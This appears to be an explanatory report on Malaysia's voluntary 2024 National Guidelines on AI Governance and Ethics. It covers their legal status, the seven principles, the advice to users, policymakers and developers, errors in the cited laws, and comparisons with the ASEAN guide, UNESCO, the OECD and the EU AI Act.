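# Malaysia's 2024 National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics

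## What are the Guidelines, and are they legally binding?

The National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guidelines, or AIGE) are Malaysia's national code of conduct for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) published them on 20 September 2024. They contain seven principles, including fairness, privacy and accountability, and advice for AI users, policymakers, and those who build or sell AI. The Guidelines are not legally binding, though a company that ignores them may well break existing Malaysian law through the same conduct.

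Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched the Guidelines in Putrajaya with the Digital Minister present, according to The Edge Malaysia (2024). The launch came about six months later than the ministry had planned. Earlier in 2024, the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said the text needed "a little bit of fine-tuning" before it went to Cabinet, The Sun reported.

The Guidelines carry out part of an older plan, the Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (the Roadmap), which MOSTI launched in August 2022. The Roadmap is mainly an economic strategy. *Advancing with AI at the fore*, by the computer scientist Sharef, describes its aim as starting a thriving AI industry in Malaysia and getting companies and universities to build AI systems. A national committee on blockchain and AI coordinates the work. But the Roadmap also contained the seven principles, and it led to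 two action plans on ethics. The first was to write national guidelines, and it produced the Guidelines. The second was to make responsible AI routine in institutions. The Roadmap had about fifteen months left to run when the Guidelines appeared.

The Guidelines' origins explain their tone. In its launch statement, MOSTI (2024) listed five objectives: to support the Roadmap, to help organisations apply the seven principles, to build trust in AI, to manage its risks, and to make the most of it for productivity, growth and competitiveness. Only one of the five is specifically about risk, and the ministry treats public trust largely as a condition for wider adoption.

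MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* is about 135 pages long and has five sections. Section 1 gives the objectives. Section 2 introduces AI, its ethical problems and the values that Malaysia wants it to respect. Section 3 contains the guidance, in three parts: Part A for end users, Part B for policymakers, and Part C for developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers. Section 4 compares the Guidelines with foreign and international frameworks, and Section 5 sets out next steps. Eight appendices follow, with lists of laws and technical standards, sample performance measures and a model code of ethics. An organisation can belong to more than one of the groups in Section 3. For example, a bank that writes its own AI policy, builds a chatbot and gives its staff bought-in software would have reason to read all three parts.

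### Who wrote them, and on what evidence

The acknowledgements begin with MOSTI, the Ministry of Digital and a team from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, a public university. The first person named is Aini Suzana Ariffin, an associate professor. The long list of contributors that follows does not distinguish those who drafted the text from those who only commented. It includes the cyber security agency, the communications regulator, the personal data protection department and the Attorney General's Chambers. The businesses listed include Microsoft, Intel, Salesforce, the national oil company Petronas and smaller Malaysian firms, along with trade groups such as PIKOM, the Asia Internet Coalition and the US-ASEAN Business Council. The Federation of Malaysian Consumers Associations is also listed, but businesses and trade groups outnumber consumer groups. Four of the companies (Petronas, TIME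 dotCom, WISE AI and Anhsin Technology) also appear in Part C as examples of good practice.

MOSTI seems to have pasted comments from the consultation into the Guidelines and accidentally published them unresolved. In the middle of the chapter on responsible AI, an unnamed reviewer asks for "clarification on how these additional values will be integrated" and complains that the meaning of the principles varies from section to section. Another passage argues for dividing responsibility along the supply chain, and twice gives "B2B companies like Salesforce" (firms that sell to other businesses) as an example of suppliers that cannot easily control what customers do with their data. These comments are embarrassing in a voluntary code, but if the Guidelines were a statute, a court would have to decide what they meant.

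MOSTI also cites a 2021–2022 study of how people perceived AI. Most respondents disagreed that AI applications and systems were secure (84%), that users' privacy was adequately safeguarded (84%), that Malaysia had a dedicated body to plan and manage AI initiatives (87%), and that the authorities were reviewing and updating policies and regulations to speed up AI development (92%). The ministry lists the government's response beside each result, giving the seven principles for the first two, a governance structure for the third, and the Guidelines themselves for the fourth.

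The study is fair evidence that officials and businesses near the capital thought the rules were lagging behind, but weak evidence of what Malaysians in general thought. MOSTI describes the sample as "250 government staff, industry and associations totalling of 800 respondents", all in the Klang Valley, the urban region around Kuala Lumpur. That probably means 800 people, of whom 250 worked for the government. The ministry does not explain how they were chosen, and its description does not mention ordinary consumers. The prompts are also fragments rather than full statements. Someone who disagreed with "Study, review and update related AI policies" might have meant that nobody was doing this or that nobody should, and the ministry plainly assumes the former. Most of the study period also fell before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, after which many people's idea of AI changed.

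### Legal status

The Guidelines are not legally binding. MOSTI hopes for "voluntary adoption of the seven AI Principles" by developers and deployers (organisations that put an AI system to use, whether or not they built it), who must still follow the laws that apply to them. The ministry wants organisations to apply the Guidelines "as part of a self-governance mechanism", meaning they assess and audit their own systems. The Guidelines create no regulator or penalties. Because they did not have to pass through Parliament, the ministry can revise them at any time, and it promises to do so regularly.

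Some passages sound stricter. Part A lists what consumers "must" have, including a right to have their personal data deleted and a right to deal with a human instead of a machine. The ministry is advocating these rights, but the list does not create them.

Public statements around the launch added to the confusion. On 24 August 2024, Chang announced that the framework would contain guidelines and regulations that stakeholders in every sector "must adhere to", according to the national news agency, Bernama (2024). At the launch four weeks later, he called it an initial reference for industry and not a legal requirement. "Before introducing new laws, we want these guidelines to act as a reference", he said in The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024), adding that he hoped parts of the text would eventually become law. The law firm Skrine, in *National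 Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics Launched*, also understood the minister to mean that the Guidelines were voluntary guidance for industry while the government developed laws to regulate AI.

Azree Nazri, president of the Artificial Intelligence Society Malaysia and one of the contributors the ministry thanks, told The Star the day after the launch (*Expert*) that limiting the Guidelines to government entities would reduce their impact, since private companies do most AI development. The Guidelines have no such limit, and all of Part C addresses industry. Azree also argued, more convincingly, that companies need a reason to adopt voluntary guidelines, and suggested tax breaks, grants and public recognition. The Guidelines offer firms a better reputation and customer trust, which are weaker incentives.

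It was unclear how long the Guidelines would stay voluntary. In May 2025, eight months after the launch, Chang said that there were no plans yet to draft a law on the misuse of AI and that the Guidelines were sufficient for now (Free Malaysia Today, *No plans yet for law on misuse of AI, says minister*, 2025). The government has since proposed an AI Governance Bill, but the Guidelines remain voluntary.

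The Guidelines can become binding on a particular company through a contract. MOSTI encourages suppliers to negotiate clauses on responsible AI with their clients. Once both sides have signed such a clause, the supplier owes its client whatever it promised there. Because this duty comes from the contract, a member of the public harmed by the system would not normally be able to rely on it.

### What "voluntary" leaves in force

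Malaysia had no law specific to AI when the Guidelines were written. MOSTI's position was that the Federal Constitution and every statute in force could still apply to AI. If one of the seven principles conflicts with the Constitution, the Constitution prevails. Article 4(1) makes the Constitution the supreme law and voids any later law to the extent that it is inconsistent, so a ministry's guidance could hardly override it. MOSTI also places AI within federal powers, so it expects any dedicated AI law to be federal.

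One existing statute that applies to AI is the Personal Data Protection Act 2010, which covers personal data in commercial transactions and is enforced by a department under the Ministry of Digital. A retailer that wants to train a recommendation system on its customers' purchase records can choose whether to follow the Guidelines' advice on privacy. The Act, however, requires it to have consent and a lawful purpose, tell customers what the data is for, keep the data secure and accurate, and delete it when it is no longer necessary. Customers can also ask to see what the retailer holds on them. These rules apply whether or not the retailer uses AI. The Act does not cover data that people handle outside commercial transactions, and the ministry's summary of its principles includes no general right to deletion on request, which Part A of the Guidelines advocates.

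Consumer law is the second example. The ministry cites the Consumer Protection Act 1999 for its rules on unfair trade practices, and lists it in support of both fairness and reliability. A seller whose chatbot misleads buyers about a product could not expect to escape those rules by blaming the software. For generative AI, MOSTI suggests changing the law so that companies would have to disclose when AI has produced content and would face defined liability when that content causes harm. This implies that the ministry did not think existing law settled either point. Elsewhere it concedes that current laws often fall short when applied to AI.

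### Errors in the list of existing laws

The ministry lists 21 entries to show which laws already support the principles, and warns readers not to treat the list as an exclusive legal reference. Many of the entries are real and in force, such as the Computer Crimes Act 1997 and the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, but the list has enough problems to need the warning. The Consumer Protection Act appears twice, and the Malaysian Code on Corporate Governance is not an Act. The "Corruption Act 1997" can only be the Anti-Corruption Act of that year, which Parliament repealed when it passed the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission Act 2009, also on the list. The Adoption Act 1952 is irrelevant to AI because it concerns the adoption of children.

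The most serious error in the list is the "Social Inclusion Act 2014", which does not exist. Michael Jeyakumar, then the member of parliament for Sungai Siput, tried to introduce a private member's bill of that name in February 2014. Its seconder, Ong Kian Ming, explained in Malay Mail (2014) that it would have created a commission to identify marginalised communities and oversee policies to help them. The Speaker rejected the bill, and campaigners were still asking the government to revive it four years later, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Activist group calls for anti-poverty law* (2018). The bill's supporters called it an "Act" in 2014, so whoever compiled the list may have assumed it had become law.

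Parliament passed the Telemedicine Act 1997 and it received royal assent, but it never came into operation. The Act leaves the minister to appoint its start date (*Telemedicine Act 1997*, Laws of Malaysia, 1997), and no minister ever did. In late 2024, within weeks of the launch of the Guidelines, the Ministry of Health was consulting the public on abolishing the Act, partly because it no longer fitted the way doctors practise telemedicine (Ng, 2024, *Malaysia*).

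These two mistakes matter because MOSTI matches each principle with supporting laws in an appendix. The only law it lists for inclusiveness is the Social Inclusion Act, which leaves that principle with no statute behind it. Malaysia's Persons with Disabilities Act 2008 would have been an obvious choice. For accountability, the appendix lists the Telemedicine Act and the Act that set up the national intellectual property office. Neither would help someone harmed by an AI system find out who is responsible.

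## What do the Guidelines ask of users, policymakers and developers?

Existing law only partly supports the seven principles, so a lot depends on how MOSTI defines them. Its fullest definitions are in section 2.7.3 of the Guidelines, which are entirely voluntary. The three parts of Section 3 restate the principles for end users, policymakers, and developers and providers, and include advice for each group.

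### The seven principles

Fairness means that an AI system should not be biased or discriminate against the people who use it. Developers should consider users' differences in age, gender, religion and ethnicity. Inclusiveness mainly concerns who benefits from AI. MOSTI gives the example of rice farmers in Kedah, a northern state, who may have little interest in AI but could gain from software that helps them choose seeds for their soil and climate. The ministry wants developers to use inclusive methods, build tools that meet the needs of vulnerable groups, and hire diverse teams.

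Under the principle of reliability, safety and control, developers should test systems thoroughly and make them "fail-safe by default", so that a fault does not put anyone in danger. Humans must keep ultimate control in high-risk uses such as self-driving cars and weapons. Under privacy and security, developers must protect personal data throughout a system's life and get consent "where necessary" before using or disclosing it. The definition does not explain when consent is necessary, so for commercial data a company would have to look to the Personal Data Protection Act.

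Transparency has the most specific definition. It applies mainly where AI is part of a decision, and it has five elements:

- disclosure that an AI system is involved in the decision
- the system's intended purpose
- its training data, including any historical or social biases in the data and the checks on its quality
- how the organisation maintains and assesses the system
- a way to challenge the system's decisions

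The last of the five items is closer to a right of appeal than to transparency, but it is probably the most useful to someone rejected by an automated decision.

The accountability principle makes developers, owners of AI models and "AI actors" answerable for the success or failure of a system. At the design stage, MOSTI asks them to consider the system's purpose, what the technology can do, its quality and reliability, and any sensitive users. MOSTI does not say how to divide the blame when several companies are involved.

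The pursuit of human benefit and happiness is the vaguest principle. AI should improve people's lives, and nobody should use it for malicious purposes. It would be hard to show that payroll software makes anyone happier. But this is also where the ministry deals with human oversight, which is much more practical. It names three forms:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
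- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it once it is running.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it.

MOSTI does not say which form of human oversight suits which use. A lender could therefore claim to have human oversight because a manager looks at monthly totals, even though this would not help a customer whose application the system had wrongly refused.

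### Part A: end users

Part A lists eight dos and eight don'ts for end users. They should work out what they need AI for, explore it, protect their personal data, adopt ethical guidelines, improve their skills, keep up to date, accept the benefits of AI and invest in it. They should not underestimate its complexity, ignore the human element, neglect privacy, overlook safety, chase hype, depend on AI too heavily, trust unreliable sources or disregard regulations.

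Much of the advice to end users reads like advice to a company. For instance, end users should follow the rules "in your industry and region", and Part C has a very similar list for businesses. The ministry counts organisations as end users, but an individual using a chatbot can use perhaps half of the advice. The warnings about personal data, unreliable sources and overdependence are the most useful.

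The nine consumer protection points are more substantial. The first is that companies should respect consumer rights in general, and the ninth is that developers and deployers should set up systems that make those rights available. The other seven are specific rights, few of which Malaysian law fully provided when the Guidelines appeared.

| Right that MOSTI advocates | Position in Malaysian law in 2024 |
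|---|---|
| To know when an algorithm uses their data to make an offer or decision, or passes it to others | Partly. Businesses had to explain why they were collecting personal data and get consent to disclose it, but had no general duty to mention an algorithm. |
| To object and receive an explanation | Partly. People could withdraw consent to the use of their data, but had no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. |
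| To have personal data deleted | Partly. Businesses had to delete data they no longer needed, but not simply because a customer asked. |
| To deal with a human instead of AI | No. |
| To get redress and compensation for damage | Partly. Ordinary consumer and contract law applied, but no law defined liability for harm caused by AI. |
| To seek redress in court as a group | No right specific to AI. |
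| To complain to a supervisory authority or take legal action | Partly. The data protection department enforced data law, but no regulator was responsible for AI as such. |

MOSTI states these rights without limits. Read literally, the right to deal with a human would let a customer insist on one for any automated service, however trivial. A law granting these rights would need exceptions and would have to specify how detailed an explanation must be.

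### Part B: policymakers

"Policymaker" here covers government agencies, industry associations and companies that set rules for their own supply chains, with Petronas as the ministry's example. Part B turns each principle into tasks for these bodies. For fairness, they should write rules on unbiased data collection and require regular audits. For reliability, they should develop certification standards. They should strengthen data protection law to protect privacy, and arrange checks on how AI affects different groups to support inclusiveness. For transparency, they should make organisations explain their algorithms and disclose their data sources. Accountability needs a legal framework that assigns responsibility, and the last principle needs policies that put social benefit first.

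Several of these tasks are for government, because a trade association cannot pass a data protection law or decide who is liable in court. The sample checklist is more useful to companies, which can adapt it. It suggests auditing training data, protecting whistleblowers, logging who has accessed and changed a system, and making backup plans in case attackers compromise it. MOSTI wrote the checklist with cyber security in mind, so even its advice on accountability covers security logs and data tracking but not compensation for people a system has harmed.

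Part B also describes how to set up an AI governance system. Policymakers check which laws apply, adopt technical and ethical standards, give each person involved a defined role, arrange audits and monitor the results against set measures. They can consult the EU's risk categories, which the ministry reproduces, to judge how strict the rules should be. The Guidelines also list basic questions for anyone designing such a system, including one about the consequences of governance failures, but they set no such consequences themselves.

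Public bodies can get more practical help than the National Guidelines offer from Jabatan Digital Negara, the national digital department. Its public-sector guidelines take an agency step by step from the first idea for an AI system to its launch, and its advisory team answers agencies' questions.

### Part C: developers and providers

Part C is the longest and most technical part. It recommends that developers begin with data governance, which involves gathering representative data, labelling it accurately and protecting any personal information in it. Developers then choose a suitable model, train it and validate it on a separate dataset. Validation checks for overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new cases.

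Once the system is in use, developers should explain its limits to users and give them a way to report problems. They should also monitor it for bias and for data drift, which happens when new data stops resembling the model's training data. For example, a credit model trained during a boom may be less accurate in a recession. Developers should test every update before release and build in an emergency shut-off in case the system behaves unexpectedly or raises ethical concerns. The remaining steps are to measure the system's performance against the principles, analyse its risks, act on feedback, document the whole process, and report to users, regulators and the public.

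The Guidelines oddly place risk analysis after deployment. In Part B, MOSTI says that risk management belongs at every stage, so developers should probably treat the process as a cycle and start analysing risks before launch. The *Practical Guide* from the National AI Office, which develops AI policy under the Ministry of Digital, more clearly tells organisations to weigh risks against rewards before they adopt AI. MOSTI also doesn't say who may use the emergency shut-off or what happens to pending decisions.

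The advice on measurement is uneven. For testing, the ministry recommends standard measures such as precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). If a model predicts that 100 borrowers will default and 80 of them do, its precision is 80%. If 160 borrowers defaulted in total, its recall is 50%. These measures are sensible, but the examples for safety include crime rates and an aviation safety index, and those for happiness include a "Happy City Index" covering transport and housing. A software company could use almost none of these to judge its own product. The table of suggested measures for the principles leaves out transparency and accountability.

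#### Contractors

Many developers build what a client has specified. MOSTI imagines a contractor asking how to follow the principles when the contract does not mention responsible AI. It advises the contractor to persuade the client by explaining the risks to the client's executives, project managers and procurement staff, and to try to negotiate clauses on ethics, transparency and accountability. The contractor can also follow the principles in its own work and use the results as a demonstration.

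The ministry admits that this is "challenging but not impossible". The client controls the budget, and a small contractor that asks for extra testing may lose the job to a cheaper rival. It would make more sense to put this duty mainly on the client, who can require responsible AI in the tender so that every bidder has to include the cost.

#### The sample code of ethics

An appendix contains a sample code of ethics for organisations to adopt, which is more concrete than the principles. Under the code, employers should tell staff when they use AI at work, and should check whether a recruitment tool learned from data that could lead to discrimination. Before buying from vendors, organisations should require them to apply the same rules. Organisations should also make sure that people can change a system's behaviour to prevent harm, and take more care when deploying a system whose decisions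 are hard to explain.

The text looks like an adapted corporate policy. One heading refers to "Our AI", and the data protection section names the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but not Malaysia's own data protection Act. The section also mentions the European right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. A Malaysian customer of a Malaysian bank would not normally have that right, so a company that copied the code unchanged could mislead its customers.

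#### WISE AI

WISE AI, one of MOSTI's four example companies, is a Malaysian firm that checks identities online so that customers can open accounts remotely. Its software reads an identity card, looks for signs of fraud, confirms that a live person is in front of the camera, and compares the person's face with the card. The company says it keeps the data in Malaysia and designed the system for the wide variety of faces in Southeast Asia. Designing for that variety is sensible because face recognition often works less well on groups that are rare in its training data.

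The evidence is thin, however. Under fairness, WISE AI claims "no bias" in its data and modelling but gives no error rates for different ethnic groups. Under accountability, it offers a false acceptance rate below 5% as an example of best practice, which means a system could wrongly accept 49 of every 1,000 impostors and still meet the target. That seems high for opening bank accounts, although the other checks might catch some of the impostors. Under transparency, the company discloses who owns its technology, which is not one of the ministry's five elements. It also says that the US standards agency, NIST, has certified its face recognition, but NIST's programme tests algorithms and does not certify them.

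### A refused loan

MOSTI's list of ethical problems includes cases where customers demand reasons after an algorithm denies them credit. This could happen, for example, when a bank assesses loan applications with a scoring system it bought from a vendor.

The consumer protection points are plainly meant for people in the applicant's position, even though the bank uses the system and the applicant is not strictly an end user. The applicant should be able to learn that software scored the application, get an explanation, object, speak to a human and seek compensation for any damage. If the bank refuses all of this, the applicant cannot enforce the Guidelines. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, they can ask to see the data the bank holds on them. That might reveal a mistake, such as an income figure with a missing digit, but not necessarily how the system weighed the figure.

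The bank is a policymaker as well as an end user if it sets rules for its suppliers. Under Part B, it should audit the training data and the results, decide who is responsible for the system, and require documentation from the vendor. One suggested measure is demographic parity, which compares outcomes across groups. If the bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. This gives the bank a reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination, because incomes and debts may differ between the groups. MOSTI does not say how large a gap is acceptable. The bank will find it harder to check whether its refusals were correct, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

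If the bank does none of this, it faces no penalty under the Guidelines, though existing law still applies. It also answers to Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, which the ministry names as one of the sector regulators.

The vendor should have trained the system on representative data, tested it, documented it and told the bank about its limits. If the contract doesn't mention responsible AI, the vendor should also try to persuade the bank to add it. A vendor that ignores Part C may lose business, but the bank can make a claim only if the vendor has broken a term of the contract or some other legal duty. The applicant has no contract with the vendor.

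### Conflicting definitions and stray comments

The vendor's system might also be sound while the bank feeds it biased data. According to one passage in the Guidelines, a model can work as designed and still produce bad results, and each company's duties should depend on its role, the risk, and its control over the data. This is reasonable and would help the bank and the vendor divide responsibility. But this is the Salesforce passage, which is apparently one of the reviewers' comments left in by mistake. The argument would suit Salesforce, though the text doesn't identify its author. The official definition of accountability does not divide responsibility in this way.

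MLex's *Malaysia publishes draft guidelines for AI governance and ethics* reported that the ministry had released a draft for public input, and the comments may have come from that process. They appear in two copies of the Guidelines, so they are not a fault in a single file. One copy is hosted by Universiti Pendidikan Sultan Idris, a Malaysian public university. The other is at Canterbury Christ Church University in England, whose repository lists it as MOSTI's *National guidelines on AI governance and ethics* (2024) and dates it to the day of the launch. Both carry the ministry's imprint.

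The Canterbury copy seems to be the later one, because someone has proofread it. The Prime Minister's first name, "Anuar" in the Malaysian copy, is corrected to "Anwar", and a wrong reference to an international standard is gone. In the Malaysian copy, one reviewer's comment breaks off mid-sentence and runs into a "suggested revision". In the Canterbury copy, MOSTI has joined the two into a single sentence that makes no sense. The reviewer had sensibly suggested defining each principle once, in detail, and having every other section refer back to that definition, with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as a model.

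Nobody acted on that comment, and the definitions still vary. Transparency in section 2.7.3 is about decisions made with AI. In Part A it is mostly about what a company does with personal data, and in Part C it is about explaining a system's abilities and limits. MOSTI calls transparency the seventh principle in one place and lists it fifth in another. A sentence in Part B says that privacy and security "should not be enacted under Responsible AI", which contradicts the list of principles and may be another stray comment. The checklist gives privacy the same three measures as reliability, all about cyber security, so it omits consent. Part C refers readers to Appendix 9, but there are only eight appendices.

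Part of the variation is deliberate, because MOSTI expects each group to interpret the principles for its own sector. The ministry promises to develop working definitions as the country adopts more AI. In a statement on the news site Malaysiakini, it also encouraged industries to write their own guidelines.

For now, a company can choose whichever definition is easiest to meet and say that it follows the Guidelines, much as WISE AI does with transparency. A company that seriously wants to comply should start from section 2.7.3, which Part A cites for the definitions, add any stricter advice from the part that applies to it, and record which version it used. Contracts need the most care, because a clause that only requires a vendor to "comply with the seven principles" invites a dispute over what they mean. The bank in the loan example would do better to specify the tests, documents and explanations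 it expects.

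## How do the Guidelines compare with the ASEAN guide and other frameworks?

Companies that work across Southeast Asia have two sets of seven AI principles to consider, one from Malaysia and one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Malaysia belongs. ASEAN's digital ministers adopted their regional guide on 2 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Malaysia launched its Guidelines seven months later. Both texts are voluntary, and their principles overlap heavily. The ASEAN guide gives companies more help in deciding how much human oversight a system needs, while the Guidelines offer more to the public.

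### The ASEAN guide

ASEAN wrote its guide for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, which mainly makes predictions and recommendations and does not generate content. ASEAN (2024) called the guide "business-friendly" in a bulletin for companies. The table pairs each Malaysian principle with its nearest ASEAN equivalent.

| Malaysia | ASEAN | Main differences in the definitions |
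|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness and equity | Both oppose discrimination. ASEAN also tells deployers to test regularly for bias and correct it. |
| Reliability, safety and control | Security and safety; robustness and reliability | Malaysia includes military AI, which is mostly outside the ASEAN guide. ASEAN names specific attacks, such as tampering with training data. |
| Privacy and security | Privacy and data governance | ASEAN warns against collecting unnecessary data, and accepts legal grounds other than consent. |
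| Inclusiveness | No separate principle | Malaysia asks for tools that suit vulnerable groups, and for diverse development teams. |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Malaysia includes a way to challenge decisions. ASEAN suggests substitutes, such as audit trails, for systems that nobody can explain. |
| Accountability | Accountability and integrity | ASEAN holds deployers accountable for a system's decisions. Malaysia names developers, model owners and "AI actors". |
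| Pursuit of human benefit and happiness | Human-centricity | ASEAN also warns against manipulative design and careless disruption of jobs. |

The ASEAN guide also lists happiness, seemingly the most distinctive of Malaysia's principles, among the human benefits that AI should pursue. Malaysia is unusual only in putting happiness in the title of a principle.

Some of the wording in the Guidelines and the ASEAN guide is identical. Both contain the sentence "AI systems are different from legacy technologies and may pose unfamiliar risks". MOSTI then hopes for greater use of AI "in the region", a phrase that also appears in the ASEAN guide and is odd in a national document. The ministry probably copied the passage, although both texts could have drawn on an earlier source. The Guidelines do not list the ASEAN guide in their references.

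#### Human oversight

Unlike MOSTI, ASEAN matches forms of human oversight to levels of risk. A deployer first estimates how severe the harm from a system could be and how likely it is, then chooses one of three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations and a person takes every decision.
- With a human over the loop, the AI acts under supervision and a person can step in.
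- With a human out of the loop, the AI acts alone and nobody can override it.

Systems with a high risk of serious harm should generally have a human in the loop. Deployers should also consider whether people can reverse the harm and whether human involvement is practical, since nobody can approve each trade in a high-speed market.

For the refused loan, this method would probably lead the bank to have a loan officer decide, using the software's score as one piece of evidence. ASEAN also warns that staff can get so used to clicking "approve" that they miss the occasional error. The method's weakness is that the bank rates its own risk and ASEAN sets no numerical thresholds, so a bank that wants full automation can justify a lower rating.

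#### Tools, audience and legal status

ASEAN's most useful tool is a risk assessment template adapted from one by Singapore's data protection commission. It has questions about the system's purpose, the quality of its data, who is in charge and what could go wrong, with suggested practices and a space for each answer. A company that completes it has a written record to show an auditor. MOSTI provides a checklist, but for impact assessments it mostly refers readers to other organisations' tools. Its appendix on one of them, the Responsible AI Impact Assessment, gives little more than that assessment's section headings.

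ASEAN's examples are also more practical. Singapore's government lets its product teams experiment freely with large language models (the technology behind chatbots), but they need a central group's approval before they test a product on people outside the team, and again before they release it to all intended users. A Malaysian company could copy this procedure, while WISE AI's claim of "no bias" doesn't include any steps to follow.

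The ASEAN guide protects the public less than MOSTI's Guidelines do. It addresses developers, deployers and, in two sections, policymakers, and has no equivalent of MOSTI's nine consumer protection points. MOSTI says that consumers "must" be able to deal with a human, while ASEAN considers it "reasonable" to offer human review of automated decisions with a significant effect. ASEAN also lets deployers weigh the cost of running a parallel system before they allow customers to opt out of AI, whereas MOSTI's list has no such exceptions.

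ASEAN also encourages national authorities to refer to its guide, but Malaysia was free to ignore it.

### UNESCO, the OECD and the benchmarking table

MOSTI presents its principles as Malaysia's way of supporting the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 UNESCO member states adopted in November 2021. Most of UNESCO's ten principles have a Malaysian counterpart. The biggest gap is proportionality, which says nobody should use AI beyond what a legitimate aim requires, so an organisation has to ask whether it should use AI at all. MOSTI warns users against hype but also tells them to invest in AI, and none of its seven principles clearly gives a reason to reject a system as excessive. UNESCO also opposes using AI for social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour) and mass surveillance, but the seven principles contain no such limits.

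The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that does not include Malaysia, published its AI principles in 2019. Five concern AI itself and are close to Malaysia's. The other five are recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI, but MOSTI used the 2019 version in its comparison four months later. Neither the OECD principles nor UNESCO's recommendation is legally binding. Both mainly address governments, so the Guidelines add to them by giving separate advice to users and companies.

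MOSTI compares foreign frameworks in a benchmarking table, which covers seven documents:

- the OECD principles
- the UNESCO recommendation
- the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines
- British guidelines on government purchases of AI
- the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*
- a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI
- Japan's guidelines for companies

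The ministry says benchmarking helps to identify "commonalities and differences", but its table has no column for Malaysia, and the row on similarities repeats one sentence for all seven frameworks. The table also leaves out the ASEAN guide, which the ministry describes earlier in the document. A Malaysian company would probably have learned more from a comparison with the ASEAN guide than from one with British procurement advice.

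### The EU's risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act has compliance obligations and enforcement mechanisms, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts with ASEAN's voluntary approach. Part B of the Guidelines summarises the Act's risk tiers for policymakers to consult, but the summary is unreliable. MOSTI took the tiers from a European Parliament explainer that it dates to 2023, before the EU had finalised the law.

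| Tier | MOSTI's summary | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Manipulation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and "real-time and remote" identification by face or other biometrics | Bans these under specific conditions. The ban on live face recognition covers police use in public places and has exceptions. The Act also bans most software that infers emotions at work or school. |
| High | AI in products, and sensitive uses such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and border control | Similar, but the list also includes credit scoring of individuals. It excludes biometric software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. |
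| Limited | Combined with the minimal tier; people should know when they are dealing with AI or deepfakes | Requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes. |
| Minimal | Games and spam filters, but also AI that can "understand emotions, and recognize faces" | Sets no special duties for games and spam filters. Many emotion and face recognition systems are high-risk, and some are illegal. |

The last row contains the worst mistake. A policymaker who relied on it could leave face recognition unregulated, although the same summary puts biometrics in the two highest tiers. Under MOSTI's version, WISE AI's identity checks would be high-risk, though they probably would not be under the Act. The bank in the loan example would not learn from it that its scoring system would be high-risk in Europe. MOSTI's version also omits the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many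 different tasks.

MOSTI writes that systems in the top tier "must be prohibited", but the Guidelines that reproduce these tiers are voluntary, so a ban would need a Malaysian law. The proposed AI Governance Bill would take its own risk-based approach. The European Act can still directly bind a Malaysian company that sells an AI system in the EU or whose system produces output used there.

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. MOSTI expected the EU to adopt the high-risk requirements fully in 2024, but they were not due to start until August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that took effect that month had postponed them. Rules for uses such as credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August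 2028.

### Rukun Negara, Islam and the Constitution

MOSTI did not want all its ethics to come from abroad, so it links the Guidelines' principles to Rukun Negara, the five National Principles that Malaysia proclaimed in August 1970, the year after deadly race riots in Kuala Lumpur. It pairs belief in God with fairness, and loyalty to King and country with transparency. It links the supremacy of the Constitution and the rule of law to safety, inclusivity and human control, and courtesy and morality to human dignity, including privacy.

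These links mostly give new reasons for existing duties. A developer who tests for religious bias out of belief in God does the same work as one who follows the fairness principle, which already mentions religion. Some of the links are strained, such as the one between loyalty to the King and transparency, which rests partly on the King's role as a symbol of unity. Under the same heading, MOSTI asks developers to safeguard national security. This could change the transparency duty in practice, because an agency could cite security to justify disclosing less about a system. The ministry does not explain how to balance security and transparency.

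MOSTI makes a similar argument in a page on Islam, which describes humans as *khalifah*, stewards who answer to God for how they use the world's resources. According to MOSTI, Islam accepts new technology if ethics guide it and people keep authority over machines. The page also covers autonomous weapons, the environment and the need to retrain workers. It may persuade Muslim readers, who are a majority in Malaysia, that responsible AI fits their faith, but it adds no specific duty. For example, it doesn't address whether an Islamic bank may use software to judge if a product complies with religious law. MOSTI also reports what "Muslim participants believe" without saying who they were or what they participated in.

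The Constitution overrides the Guidelines' principles in any conflict. Article 153 allows the state to reserve a share of public service posts, scholarships and business permits for Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak. A developer who read only the fairness principle might conclude that they should not build software that favours applicants by ethnicity. But if the software applies a lawful quota under Article 153, the Constitution prevails and the developer can build it. MOSTI does not discuss this case, though it is probably the clearest example of a national value changing what a developer should do. A private bank could not use Article 153 to justify a biased credit model.

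### Generative AI

The Guidelines mostly leave generative AI to their next version. MOSTI says the government is still exploring policy, opportunities and risks, including intellectual property. This was a serious gap by September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. Two of the ministry's example companies already used generative AI, Petronas in its internal search tool and Anhsin Technology in chatbots for schools.

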